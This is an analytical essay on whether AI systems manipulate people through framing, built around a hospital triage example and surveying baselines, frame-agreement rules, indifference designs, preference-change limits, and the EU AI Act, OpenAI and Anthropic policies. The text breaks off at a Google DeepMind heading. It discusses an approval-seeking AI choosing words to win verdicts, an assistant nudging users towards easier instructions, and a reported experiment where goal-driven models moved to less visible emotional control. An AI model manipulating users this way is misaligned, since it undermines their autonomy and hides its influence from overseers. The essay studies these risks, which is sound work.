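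The reply exempts a good deal of useful information from the penalty. If Ana learns that the policy would save four extra lives instead of one, she changes her verdict but not her values, just as Harms would change plans on hearing about the shop. The pig stories are a harder case, since they may be true, and someone who came to care more about pigs might be glad to have heard them. A frame is harder still, because Ana learns nothing about the hospital from the word "abandons" and still cares about the same two things after reading it, but she weighs them differently. If that weight is one of her terminal values, the penalty applies, but in the open cases she had no exact weight for the frame to change. The AI could only compare the weight she arrives at with the one she would have reached after reading some other description.

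The baseline also includes whatever other people would have done to Ana. Harms would let the AI tell the pig stories if they were needed to offset some other pressure and bring a person back towards the baseline. That doesn't help if a campaigner would have misled Ana even without the AI, because her baseline then includes the false belief and any resulting change in her values. An AI that warned her might be penalized for it.

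### What the person would conclude after ideal reflection

One can avoid that problem by measuring against an improved version of the life Ana would have led without the AI. Byrnes considers using what a person would eventually work out with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. An AI would be manipulating her if it pushed her away from those conclusions and counselling her if it pushed her towards them. Warning Ana about the campaigner would then count as counsel, and so would telling her about the pigs if she would eventually have come to care about them.

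Byrnes doubts that reflection has a well-defined result, and cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has examined the difficulty in detail. If a machine had its goal written down inside it, we could give it more knowledge and check that the goal stayed the same. People have no such record. Ideal reflection therefore has to produce their values, so nobody can test a method of reflection by comparing its results with a separate record of those values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may consider its effect brainwashing, while one who has read it will consider it insight. Which of them is right depends on whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel.

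The result may also depend on the order in which the person hears the arguments. A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes someone whose relative concern for cats and dogs shifts with each new experience, by less each time. Say that the first experience moves it by 1/2, the next by 1/4, then by 1/8, and so on. If experiences that favour cats and dogs alternate forever, starting with cats, the person ends up 1/3 of a point closer to cats:

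1/2 − 1/4 + 1/8 − 1/16 + … = 1/3.

A person who starts with dogs ends up just as far on the other side. Both versions of the person have had unlimited time and heard the same number of experiences on each side, but they still disagree.

The same commenter suggests, as a remedy, that the AI act only in ways that the person's possible future selves would like on the whole. If the experiences that could draw her towards cats and towards dogs are equally powerful, their effects cancel and her preference stays the same. But if one powerful experience favours cats and nothing comparable favours dogs, the result depends on how much weight to give the futures in which she has that experience. Giving equal weight to the futures with and without it would move her halfway towards cats, and someone has to decide whether equal weights are right.

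Ideal reflection is a good test for Ana's settled verdicts. If she would refuse to turn a patient away for the sake of one extra life no matter which arguments she heard first, an AI that gets her to approve has pushed her away from her own conclusion. In the open cases, she may end up approving if she starts with the five patients and rejecting if she starts with the sixth. Ideal reflection then allows both verdicts, so an AI that steers her to either one is moving her towards something she might have concluded by herself. This makes the test least useful where framing gives the AI the most control.

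### A frame that the AI did not choose

The ordinary no-action baseline does give an answer in the open cases, but an arbitrary one. Without the AI, Ana would have met the policy in a leaflet, a newspaper or a conversation, and each would have framed it somehow. The size of the AI's influence depends on which frame that was, as the figures from the hospital example show:

| What people would have read without the AI | Approval without the AI | Change if the AI says "saves five" | Change if the AI says "abandons one" |
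|---|---|---|---|
| "Saves five" | 60% | None | Down 20 points |
| "Abandons one" | 40% | Up 20 points | None |
| Half read each | 50% | Up 10 points | Down 10 points |

So the same sentence from the AI can count as a large influence or as none, depending on the baseline. This undermines the hope that the baseline would reveal what the public really thinks, because the leaflet's author had no better access to that than the AI has.

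However, a rule against manipulation may not need the true verdict. The complaint about the approval-seeking system was that its goal determined what people said. A system bound to the baseline can't do that, even if the baseline is arbitrary, because the frame was in place before the system had anything to gain from it. In the earlier example of ten policies put to a vote, suppose the hospital's old leaflets happen to favour approval on five and rejection on five, so five policies pass without the AI. If all ten pass after an AI rewrites the leaflets, we can measure the AI's effect as five extra approvals without knowing how many policies deserved to pass.

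An AI that has to match the baseline must do so even when the other frame would earn it a higher score, so its goal has no effect on which frame people get. Someone might object that leaving a frame in place is also a choice. Ivanković and Moles describe a cafeteria expert, James, who knows how the layout he inherited affects his customers and keeps it. They suggest this may be no different from designing the layout himself. But unlike the AI, James is free to change the layout whenever another would suit him better.

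This defence depends on the baseline being independent of the AI and its owner. If the hospital writes the leaflet and also deploys the AI, it can put its preferred frame into the leaflet and let the AI preserve it. The same problem arises if an earlier version of the AI wrote the leaflet, or if most of what Ana would otherwise have read came from similar systems. A developer would need to choose the baseline before anyone knew which verdict would be convenient, and preferably take it from people with no stake in the result. Even then, the baseline would only keep control away from the AI and its owner, and a one-sided leaflet would leave Ana no better informed than before.

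### When the AI is asked to explain the policy

Comparing a person's judgment with what it would have been without the AI assumes that the AI could have done nothing. Suppose that Ana has never heard of the triage policy and asks an assistant to explain it. If the assistant stays silent, she has no judgment about the policy, so any explanation that leads her to one counts as influence. A strict rule against influence would make the assistant refuse to explain the policy, which wouldn't help Ana understand how her hospital works.

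Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing is hard to define in practice. In their example, a service can recommend either news or clickbait. They treat recommending news as inaction because a service that ranked items by users' votes would show news by default, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. They still think the definition is useful for theory, and that developers should be especially careful about influence where inaction is hard to define.

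One substitute is to ask where Ana would have gone if the assistant hadn't existed. She might have searched the web or asked a nurse, and the assistant could aim to leave her about as likely to approve as those sources would have. This prevents the assistant's own goal from influencing her verdict, but it also makes the assistant copy the sources' faults. If most websites about the policy left out the sixth patient, the assistant would depart from the baseline by mentioning the patient, even though that fact is true and relevant. Harms's distinction could exempt such facts while still holding the assistant to the baseline when choosing between "saves" and "abandons".

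The default policy Armstrong and colleagues used was an action, having the agent go and ask the mother, which suggests another substitute. A developer could likewise write one default explanation in advance for everyone, and count as influence any difference between the verdict Ana gives after the assistant's own explanation and the one she would have given after the default. Researchers could measure this across many users by giving a random group the default text. The comparison would show whether the assistant's choice of words was moving people in the direction that training rewards.

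A default explanation covers only the start of a conversation. Ana may then ask what happens to the sixth patient, whether other hospitals do the same, or what the assistant itself would choose, and each answer needs its own default. The developer can base the first explanation's framing on how other people have already described the policy, but if the policy is new, whoever writes the explanation has to decide whether it says "saves", "abandons" or both.

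## Can a constraint rest on agreement between frames or on a fair procedure?

If the triage policy is new, a developer has no existing description of it to copy. The developer could instead work out how Ana would judge the policy under several descriptions, and let the AI system act only on verdicts that stay the same across them. Or the developer could accept that her verdict depends on the description and look for a fair way to choose the description.

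### Options that win under every frame

Economists usually let people's choices decide what counts as better for them, which is awkward when someone chooses differently in different settings. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest relying only on choices that don't conflict. On their rule, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the other one when both are available. In symbols, let C(X, d) be the options a person is willing to choose from a set X under a frame d. Then x is better than y if

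y ∉ C(X, d) for every admissible X and d such that X contains both x and y.

The rule suits people like Ana because it doesn't assume a true preference behind their choices. Bernheim and Rangel treat the choices themselves as guidance and accept whatever ambiguity remains.

Suppose the hospital is considering three policies for its six patients. Under triage, the staff treat five and turn one away. An older version of triage is slower, so they treat four and turn two away. Under shared care, they divide their time among all six, and three die. Everyone they turn away dies. Ana may read a description that stresses whom each policy saves or one that stresses whom it abandons, and both give all the figures:

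| Policy | Turned away | Survivors | Ana's ranking under "saves" | Ana's ranking under "abandons" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1 | 5 | First | Second |
| Old triage | 2 | 4 | Second | Third |
| Shared care | 0 | 3 | Third | First |

Ana prefers triage to old triage under both descriptions, so the rule ranks triage higher. It doesn't rank triage against shared care, because she prefers each one under one description. An AI bound by the rule could replace old triage with triage on Ana's behalf, but it couldn't claim her support for replacing shared care with triage, or the reverse. The AI's choice of words wouldn't affect the ranking, which depends on what she would choose under every description on the list, including those the AI never used.

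Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never ranks options in a circle. If it did, each option would rank below another, so a person offered all of them could choose none, even though she has to choose one. They also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice. For example, a rule that put triage above shared care would overrule the choice Ana makes when she reads "abandons".

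### Better than inaction by every standard

*Unambiguous desirability*, a condition that Carroll and colleagues propose, requires agreement among all the people Ana could become. An AI's policy meets it if every reward function she could come to hold rates the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total reward from policy π, scored by Ana in state of mind θ, and π₀ for the policy of doing nothing. The condition is

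EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ.

This still allows an AI to change Ana as long as none of her possible selves would rather it had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues want to allow tutors and therapy chatbots, which would be useless if they couldn't change anyone.

Doing nothing always meets the condition, so they add a test of *Pareto efficiency*. A policy fails this test if another policy that meets the condition is at least as good by every reward function and better by at least one. Suppose a fitness app can send Ana no reminders, weekly reminders or daily ones. She scores these at 0, 1 and −2 when she is tired, and at 0, 3 and 5 when she has energy. Daily reminders fail the main condition because she scores them at −2 when she is tired. Weekly reminders meet it and score higher than sending none in both states, so the app should send weekly reminders.

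Often, only inaction meets the condition. Before his conversion, Bob objects to being shown conspiracy theories, so the system has to leave him alone. But Diana's case is mathematically the same, so her trainer may not nudge her to exercise either. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases the developer may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

The set of reward functions also depends on the AI's abilities, because it includes the reward function for every state of mind that some policy of the AI could produce. A more persuasive AI could produce more of these states, and the reward function for any one of them can rule out a policy. It seems right that more persuasive AIs should face tighter limits. But if an AI could persuade someone to despise medicine, the reward function they would then have could rule out giving them sound medical advice, even if the AI never persuades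 them.

### What happens when the frames disagree

A rule that requires agreement between frames gives no ranking where frames conflict, which is where framing gives an AI the most control. In the hospital example, 40% of people approve of triage under either description, 40% reject it under either, and 20% change their answer with the description. The rule gives a verdict for the first 80% and none for the rest. Adding frames leaves more people without a verdict. If each new frame changed the answers of a tenth of the people who had been consistent so far, that 80% would shrink to about 28% after ten more frames.

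The hospital still has to do something with its patients. If the AI may do anything that Ana's choices don't unambiguously rule out, it can pick triage or shared care, whichever earns it more. If it may act only with her unambiguous support, it has to leave the existing policy in place, so people who like that policy benefit from the disagreement.

The rule can also fail to rank options when Ana's own standards settle the matter. Old triage saves one more life than shared care but turns two people away, and Ana is sure that one extra life doesn't justify turning even one person away. Yet she prefers old triage when she reads the "saves" description. The rule gives that preference as much weight as any other, so it leaves the two policies unranked. To get the right answer, someone would have to remove the "saves" description from the list for this comparison.

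### Who lists the frames?

Whoever can remove descriptions from the list can largely decide the result. Triage beats shared care if "abandons" is removed, and shared care beats triage if "saves" is removed. Bernheim and Rangel show that removing situations from the list can only add rankings, while adding situations can only take rankings away. A system seeking approval therefore gains by removing descriptions, and someone defending the existing policy gains by adding them.

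Bernheim and Rangel mention that one might leave out situations that confuse or manipulate the person. But a developer who wants to use their rule to prevent manipulation can't begin with a list of manipulative frames. *Formal Raising* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in a framework that checks an AI's possible actions against ethical rules. Some rules are strict, so the AI may not break one if it has an alternative that breaks none. The AI can apply the rules correctly and still act badly if its model of the world misclassifies a manipulative action as harmless.

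The list therefore needs some independent test of which frames belong on it. Bernheim and Rangel consider several, and they can be tried on Ana:

| Test | What it would keep | Result for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate perception | Frames under which people understand their options | Keeps both descriptions, since she understands the figures in each |
| Coherence | Groups of choices that fit together | Keeps both, since her choices are consistent within each |
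| Simplicity | Easy, straightforward choices | Keeps both, since they are equally simple |
| Preponderance | The choice people make under most frames | Depends on how one counts frames |

The first test is the most useful. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who chooses one option after hearing a description and another when part of it is written. If we learn that the room was dark, we should trust the choice the person made after hearing the whole description. Similarly, a short quiz could reveal that a description of triage left Ana wrongly believing the sixth patient would recover. But we can't use a quiz to choose between two descriptions she has understood.

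Counting frames is open to manipulation, because an AI seeking approval for triage could add "rescues", "spares" and "keeps alive" to the list so that most of the frames favoured triage. One could instead weight each frame by how often people come across it in ordinary life, but a rare description may be the only one that makes the facts clear.

A developer could let anyone add a frame but allow a frame to be removed only if a test shows that people misunderstood it. An AI then couldn't create agreement by deleting inconvenient frames, although anyone could prevent agreement by adding one. Bernheim and Rangel also suggest marking doubtful cases as provisionally suspect and checking whether the conclusions change without them. If triage beats shared care only after someone removes the "abandons" frame, anyone can see which removal produced the result and ask for the reason.

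### Both descriptions, or one at random

Instead of looking for agreement, the hospital could show everyone both descriptions. The AI then couldn't win Ana's approval by leaving one out, and she would learn that there is more than one way to look at the policy. But showing both is another frame, with its own order and layout, and experiments suggest that comparing two versions can change people's answers. The hospital could randomise the order so that the AI doesn't control it. Showing every description becomes impractical when there are ten, because few people would read them all.

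The hospital could also give each person one description at random. If half read "saves" and half read "abandons", the expected result is

40% + ½ × 20% = 50% approval,

compared with 60% if everyone reads "saves" and 40% if everyone reads "abandons". The AI can no longer move the total by choosing a description. But the 20% whose answers depend on the wording now get their verdicts from a coin toss instead of from the AI, and those verdicts are no more truly theirs. If Ana's standards allow either verdict, a random frame doesn't tell the hospital which one she holds.

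The average means little here, as a vote would show. Suppose 100 people vote, divided in the same proportions, and each of the 20 frame-dependent voters is equally likely to read either description. The policy would win a majority about 41% of the time, lose about 41% of the time, and otherwise tie, depending on which description those 20 voters happened to read. Reporting the two groups separately, as 60% and 40%, would be more informative because the hospital would then know that it has no clear mandate.

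Randomising doesn't stop whoever writes the list of descriptions from influencing the result either. If the hospital chose at random among three descriptions and two of them had the same effect as "saves", expected approval would be 53%. Each additional near-copy of "saves" would bring expected approval closer to 60%.

### Letting people choose the frame or decline to answer

Asking Ana which description she wants would not settle which of her choices to trust, though it may seem more respectful and would let someone who thinks that lives saved matter most ask for the policy in those terms. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is only another choice, made in a setting of its own. Suppose an AI asked Ana whether she would like to hear about the five survivors or dwell on the one death, and she chose the survivors. We would need some reason to trust that choice over the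 one she would have made if the AI had put the question differently. Asking her to choose how to put that question raises the same problem again, and nothing guarantees that her answers at different levels will agree.

In the discussion under *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, one commenter argues that people can consent to being manipulated, and that the manipulation then counts as guidance, therapy or coaching. Another replies that some people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated. When they agreed, they were predicting that they would like the result, and they hadn't approved in advance of everything the other person might do. Ana's consent to hear only about survivors would similarly be weak evidence that she accepts every effect of doing so.

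Letting people decline to answer avoids some of these problems. If all the frame-dependent people said they were undecided, the hospital would get the same result under both descriptions, with 40% in favour, 40% against and 20% undecided. If only half of them did, "saves" would produce 50% in favour and 40% against, and "abandons" would reverse those figures. So the option protects the result only to the extent that people recognise their view is unsettled. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study often didn't, since those who reported stable opinions were no less affected by framing. An AI could also encourage people to abstain in order to keep the existing policy.

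### Separating the wording from the stake

Courts and pollsters often leave the wording of a question to someone who doesn't gain from the answer. A developer could similarly have one AI describe the policy and another act on the answers, and train the first without rewarding it for approval. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems downplay controversies about their own creators, so it also matters who built each system. If the hospital's supplier built both, the one that writes the descriptions might favour the supplier's policy even though it gained nothing itself.

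Kanwal and Tran make a similar separation in a mathematical model of how AI changes what people want. One variable stands for what the AI does, which it learns in training. Another stands for how it presents information, frames options and asks for input, which designers and institutions decide. With the two separated, one can ask which of them caused a change in someone's preferences.

The separation is harder to maintain in an assistant that writes its own sentences, because saying "the policy saves five" is both an action and a frame. Kanwal and Tran also call for algorithms that plan actions and presentation together, which would return to the AI some of the control over framing that their model gave to designers. The designers may also have a stake in the outcome. A hospital that wants the policy to pass is a poor choice to word the question, whether or not it uses an AI.

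Even a writer with no stake has to choose some description. If the writer finds "saves" clearer and uses that word for everyone, 60% will approve. Separation prevents the writer from choosing "saves" to win approval, but it doesn't cancel the word's effect. To cancel the effect, the hospital would also have to vary the wording.

### An AI that is indifferent to the verdict

Separating roles is one way to stop an AI from gaining by Ana's answer. Another is to make the AI indifferent to what she decides. Developers could try to do this by balancing its rewards for the two verdicts, but that is hard to get right. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a different design in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They worry that an assistant that scores itself by how well it carries out instructions might persuade users to give it easier ones.

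Their solution is an AI that doesn't compare outcomes across different instructions. It ranks the ways of running triage well if Ana approves, and the ways of finding an alternative if she doesn't. But it never ranks an outcome in which she approves against one in which she rejects, so it has no reason to steer her towards either. Its preferences are incomplete, as Ana's are, but the developer makes them so on purpose. Tan and colleagues say it's still unclear how to build such a system at scale. Other researchers have described a way to train an AI to have no preference about whether people shut it down, which is a related problem, but the method may not work for changes of instruction.

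Byrnes's objection to indifference is that a good explainer has to care what the listener ends up believing. People's beliefs are closely tied to what they want, so it is hard for an AI to care about one and be indifferent to the other.

In Ana's case, a developer could reward the AI for her understanding and not for her verdict. After reading the description, she would answer a few questions about how many patients die, how many the staff turn away and what would happen under shared care. The correct answers are the same whether she approves or not. The AI would then have a strong incentive to make sure she had the facts right, but no incentive to influence what she concluded from them.

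This might still favour one verdict by accident. If people answered 90% of the questions correctly after reading "saves" and 80% after reading "abandons", the AI would learn to use "saves", and approval would be 60%. Better comprehension is a fair reason to prefer a description, but a developer should compare the verdicts as well as the quiz scores, and look for a third description that people understand equally well but that changes fewer people's verdicts.

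The quiz also covers only facts. Ana may not understand the policy until she appreciates what it is like for the sixth patient to be turned away, but nobody can test for that without deciding how much the patient's experience should influence her.

### Standards that come with a role

Tan and colleagues would also change what AI systems aim at. They think it is reasonable to satisfy people's preferences in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how they would trade cost against quality. They would have an AI follow standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, when preferences are incomplete or conflict. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

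They argue that developers already do this to some extent. In RLHF, raters usually answer a question like "How well does this response follow the instructions?", which is about how good the response is of its kind, not what is best for the rater overall.

For Ana, the question would become what a good adviser would tell her, rather than which verdict she truly holds. That question can have an answer even if her preference is indeterminate. A good adviser might give both outcomes, describe shared care as the alternative, and tell the hospital that her answer depended on the wording. The standard could differ for an AI that openly campaigns for triage, just as people expect a defence lawyer, but not a judge, to argue for one side. So "this policy saves five people" could be acceptable from the campaigner's AI but not from the hospital's.

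A role standard such as "describe the policy fairly" doesn't specify which words are fair, so the parties would have to agree on something more specific. Supporters and opponents of triage could probably accept a rule that presents both descriptions in random order, because it would give neither side an advantage. They would have more trouble agreeing on a single neutral sentence.

Byrnes worries that AI could change standards of this kind. An AI that learns what is acceptable from human judgment and culture, and can also influence them, may be able to shift the standards gradually until they permit what it was trying to do. A fixed written agreement would be harder to shift than a standard that the AI keeps relearning from its users, though people would have to revise it themselves when it turned out to be wrong.

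### Limits on how far AI may change people

A fair procedure for one question doesn't cover the effect of hundreds of conversations. Kanwal and Tran propose *Constructive Alignment*, which treats alignment as a matter of governing how AI shapes preferences over time. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals to identity and lasting values. An AI should try to improve people's lives while respecting five limits:

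| Limit | What it requires | Does it restrict the choice between "saves" and "abandons"? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Not increasing conflict between a person's layers of preference | Not clearly, since either verdict can fit her values |
| Reflective endorsement | The person, as she is at the end, doesn't reject what happened | Hardly, since she may endorse whichever verdict she reached |
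| Bounded influence | Not moving her preferences too far or too fast | Yes, if the effect is large enough |
| Epistemic integrity | Not increasing her factual errors | No, since both descriptions are accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keeping her options open when her preferences are unclear | Yes, by discouraging the AI from settling the matter for her |

Bounded influence is the most precise of these. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences Ana would be expected to have with the AI and those she would be expected to have under some baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that

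Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B,

where δ limits the distance at any one time and B is a budget for the whole period. The baseline need not be inaction. For an AI tutor, they suggest it might be a human tutor.

The budget has an advantage over a limit on single conversations because it counts small shifts as they add up. Suppose B is 10 and the AI permanently moves Ana by one unit. That shift uses up the whole budget after ten steps, even if the AI does nothing more after the first. A passing effect of the same size would use only one unit, so the rule restricts lasting changes more than most framing effects.

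Using expected preferences creates a gap, however. Suppose Ana would stay undecided without the AI, at 0 on a scale from −5 (firmly against triage) to 5 (firmly in favour). With the AI, she is equally likely to end up at −5 or 5, depending on which verdict suits the AI that day. Her expected position is still 0, so Δ(t) is 0 and the AI has used none of its budget. A developer could close the gap by comparing the whole range of likely positions instead of their average.

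Kanwal and Tran don't specify the distance measure, the size of the budgets or the choice of baseline, and they say that each involves a value judgment. They also warn that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's preferences already reflect harms such as addiction or discrimination. They intend the limits to grow stricter as a system's influence increases, so a long-term companion would face more of them than a tool Ana used once.

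### What has been tested

Most of these constraints exist only on paper:

| Constraint or procedure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Agreement between frames | Mathematical proofs |
| Unambiguous desirability | Definitions and invented examples, with no data from people |
| Both frames, or a random frame | Common in experiments that measure framing, but proposed as a safeguard against AI |
| An "undecided" option | Surveys show that it changes answers |
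| Self-chosen frames and separate roles | Proposed |
| Indifference to the verdict | Proposed, with a training method for a related problem |
| Role-based standards | Proposed in full, though RLHF ratings are partly of this kind |
| Constructive Alignment | A mathematical sketch |

An experiment by Yue and colleagues on DeepSeek-V3.2 comes closest to testing indifference. In one condition, they told the model to be objective and complete, to respect the user's autonomy and to avoid subtle guidance or emotional pressure. In another, they gave it a goal such as steering the user to a particular option, prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. The instruction to be objective tended to reduce the more serious kinds of manipulation and to make users more resistant.

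The most serious tactics also became less common when the model had a goal to pursue. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model may have switched from openly changing how users thought to less visible emotional control. A developer who counted only the most serious tactics could therefore conclude that a model under pressure to steer people had become safer. Another AI model simulated the users, so the experiment can't show whether telling an assistant to be impartial would change how often real people approve of a policy like the hospital's.

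## What do current laws and developers' policies say about framing?

Researchers have barely tested those safeguards, but lawmakers and developers have already written rules against manipulation. Suppose again that, in Ana's case, the triage policy saves two more lives than shared care, so her standards allow either verdict. The AI system accurately describes both outcomes to her, and it uses the word "saves" because that word wins approval. Would any current rule forbid this?

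### The European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. *Article 5* covers systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the technique meets three further conditions. It must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken". This wording comes from the provisional agreement reproduced in Algolia's *Article 5*, and the final Act keeps the condition. Finally, the technique must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

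The system's description of the policy isn't subliminal, because Ana can read the word "saves". The examples of subliminal techniques in a recital (an explanatory passage) on artificialintelligenceact.eu are sounds, images and video that people can't perceive. The description also doesn't deceive her about the hospital, though she may be wrong about why the system chose "saves". "Purposefully manipulative" fits best, but its meaning is unclear. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) criticised the draft law for leaving core concepts undefined, and proposed definitions for all three kinds of technique.

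The same paper proposed extending the ban on manipulating behaviour to cover manipulating preferences, but the final text still refers to behaviour. If Ana merely comes to approve of the policy, the system hasn't obviously distorted her behaviour, though it may have if she then votes for the policy.

Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation requires intent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the Commission's guidelines as requiring that the system's provider or the organisation using it intend to cause significant harm. On that reading, the ban would not apply to a hospital that only wants to save lives. Although one claim concerns intent to manipulate and the other intent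 to harm, they are hard to reconcile, because someone who plans to harm people by manipulating them also intends the manipulation. The Act's wording favours the Forum's reading, since it covers systems with either "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. The disagreement matters for a system that learned in training to use the word "saves", because nobody may have intended it to do so.

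### A distorted decision needs an undistorted one

To call a decision distorted, one needs some idea of the decision without the distortion. Where Ana's standards settle the matter, they supply it.

In the open cases, a regulator would have to compare the person's decision with the one she would otherwise have made. This is the same no-action baseline, so whether the system changed her decision would depend on the wording of the hospital's leaflet.

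A changed decision can't be the whole test, since good teachers also get people to decide differently. Under the Act, the difference is whether the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. The case against the system is weak on this point because Ana knows how many patients live and die under each policy. One could argue that she isn't fully informed until she knows that another word would have reversed her answer. The recital gives this some support, because it also covers techniques that "subvert or impair" a person's autonomy or free choice. But then the system might comply simply by telling her this, and still choose words for their effect.

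Approving the policy doesn't harm Ana, so any significant harm must fall on the patients. Three of the six die under shared care, and one dies under triage. If shared care puts all six at equal risk, each has an even chance of survival, whereas triage ensures that one dies and the other five live. If a system got Ana to reject the policy by saying "abandons", two more patients would die. The harm condition therefore applies more strongly to a system that steers her against the policy than to one that steers her toward it, although both would affect her judgment in the same way.

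The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* don't make the ban much broader. They distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World describes as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy. The law firm Wiggin takes the guidelines to mean that the law targets only exploitative practices that are likely to cause serious harm. Its examples include scams aimed at older people and an algorithm that picks out people in poor neighbourhoods for predatory loans and other financial products. Almost anyone, including the victims, would agree that these practices leave the victims worse off.

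So the Act probably doesn't forbid what the system does to Ana, especially if the system discloses its purpose. The ban has applied since February 2025, and market surveillance authorities in the member states enforce it. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To bring a case about framing, an authority would need evidence of what people would have decided without the system. For a hospital's vote, it could compare voters who read the system's description with voters who read something else, but it would first have to decide what the second group should read.

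### An acknowledged disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

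Ana's case has elements of both. The system's words are honest, but she isn't fully aware of how they affect her. She may sincerely endorse her verdict, but she would have endorsed the opposite one just as sincerely under a different framing.

Two experiments that Bengio and colleagues summarise show why most cases are easier than Ana's open cases, in which neither side can point to an error. In one, 2,190 people talked with an AI system that tried to weaken their belief in a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. In the other, 1,506 people wrote about social media for five minutes with suggestions from a biased AI. Their views shifted by 13 points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. Both systems pushed people in one direction, but Bengio and colleagues call the first result arguably beneficial, and anyone defending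 it can point to a false belief that the system weakened.

Bengio and colleagues also report that labelling content as AI-generated hasn't proved effective against manipulation. A label probably wouldn't help Ana much, since she could know that an AI wrote the description and still not realize that the word "saves" decided her answer.

### OpenAI: no agenda of its own

Developers' policies cover more than the Act because they apply even to conversations that harm nobody. OpenAI's (2025) *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own, either directly or indirectly". Steering can include hiding relevant facts and "selective emphasis", so an assistant can break the rule without saying anything false. The rule also doesn't require a correct verdict. OpenAI justifies it on the grounds that forming opinions is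 central to people's autonomy and identity. OpenAI has since updated the document, most recently in August 2026, and the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this rule.

If the assistant says "saves" because it is seeking approval, it seems to break the rule, and telling Ana wouldn't help. But the phrase "of its own" leaves two gaps. First, training may give a model a habit of saying "saves" without giving it what we would naturally call an agenda. Second, the agenda may belong to someone else. OpenAI lets developers who build on its models replace the default neutrality, and gives the example of an assistant that argues against affirmative action because a developer told it to, even though the user may not know. If the hospital gave a similar instruction, the assistant would be pursuing the hospital's agenda.

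Other commitments narrow this second gap. OpenAI promises not to let its models be used for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. ChatGPT must not let third parties introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

Unless instructed otherwise, the assistant should generally answer moral questions with relevant context and without taking a stance. On sensitive topics it should avoid subjective terms, which probably rules out "abandons" and perhaps "saves". It should also give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. That is hard to apply when framing affects which view people accept, because the attention each side deserves would then depend on which description people had read. If they had read it in an assistant's replies, the level of acceptance would partly reflect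 the assistant's own influence.

Some of OpenAI's worked examples depend almost entirely on framing. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI approves of a warm yes. It marks down a reply that dwells on the nation's unfinished work, because that reply implies there is a correct way to celebrate. The approved answer uses the frame of the user, who wants reassurance. But Ana's question about a policy she has never heard of may not suggest any frame.

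An assistant can't avoid the problem by refusing to discuss a polarising topic. OpenAI considers such a refusal "itself a form of agenda", because it implicitly endorses the status quo.

### Anthropic: legitimate means

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behavior the company wants from its Claude models, says Claude should never create false impressions of itself or the world, including through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature". Claude should try to change people's beliefs or actions only through "legitimate epistemic actions", such as sharing evidence, giving well-reasoned arguments and appealing to emotions in ways that are accurate and relevant. It shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

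These rules forbid Claude from doing covertly what the system does, since Claude may not pursue hidden agendas. If the system discloses its aim, whether the rules allow its framing depends on what makes an epistemic action legitimate. A true description of the policy seems to count as sharing evidence, whatever the motive for choosing it. But a system that would have said "abandons" if that word had won more approval isn't choosing its words for the evidence they convey. Requiring emotional appeals to be accurate and relevant doesn't settle the matter, because the people saved and the person turned away are both relevant. The rules are clearer in saying that Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. The natural way to follow this would be to give Ana both descriptions.

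Anthropic allows Claude to choose some frames for their effect. In one of its examples, someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, and the owner asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight brings a clarity the owner didn't have at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared. Claude chooses this emphasis to comfort the owner, not to serve a separate goal of its own, as the system does when it chooses "saves".

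Anthropic is also concerned that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This concern applies even if no single conversation does any harm, as in the vote on ten policies.

The honesty rules cover only Claude's own sincere assertions. Claude can write a persuasive leaflet about triage at the hospital's request without breaking them, but whether it should depends on Anthropic's rules about harm. OpenAI also lets its assistant argue for one side when a user asks it to. Ana might therefore read a sentence in a leaflet that the same model shouldn't use to steer her in conversation.

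### Google DeepMind: severe harm at scale

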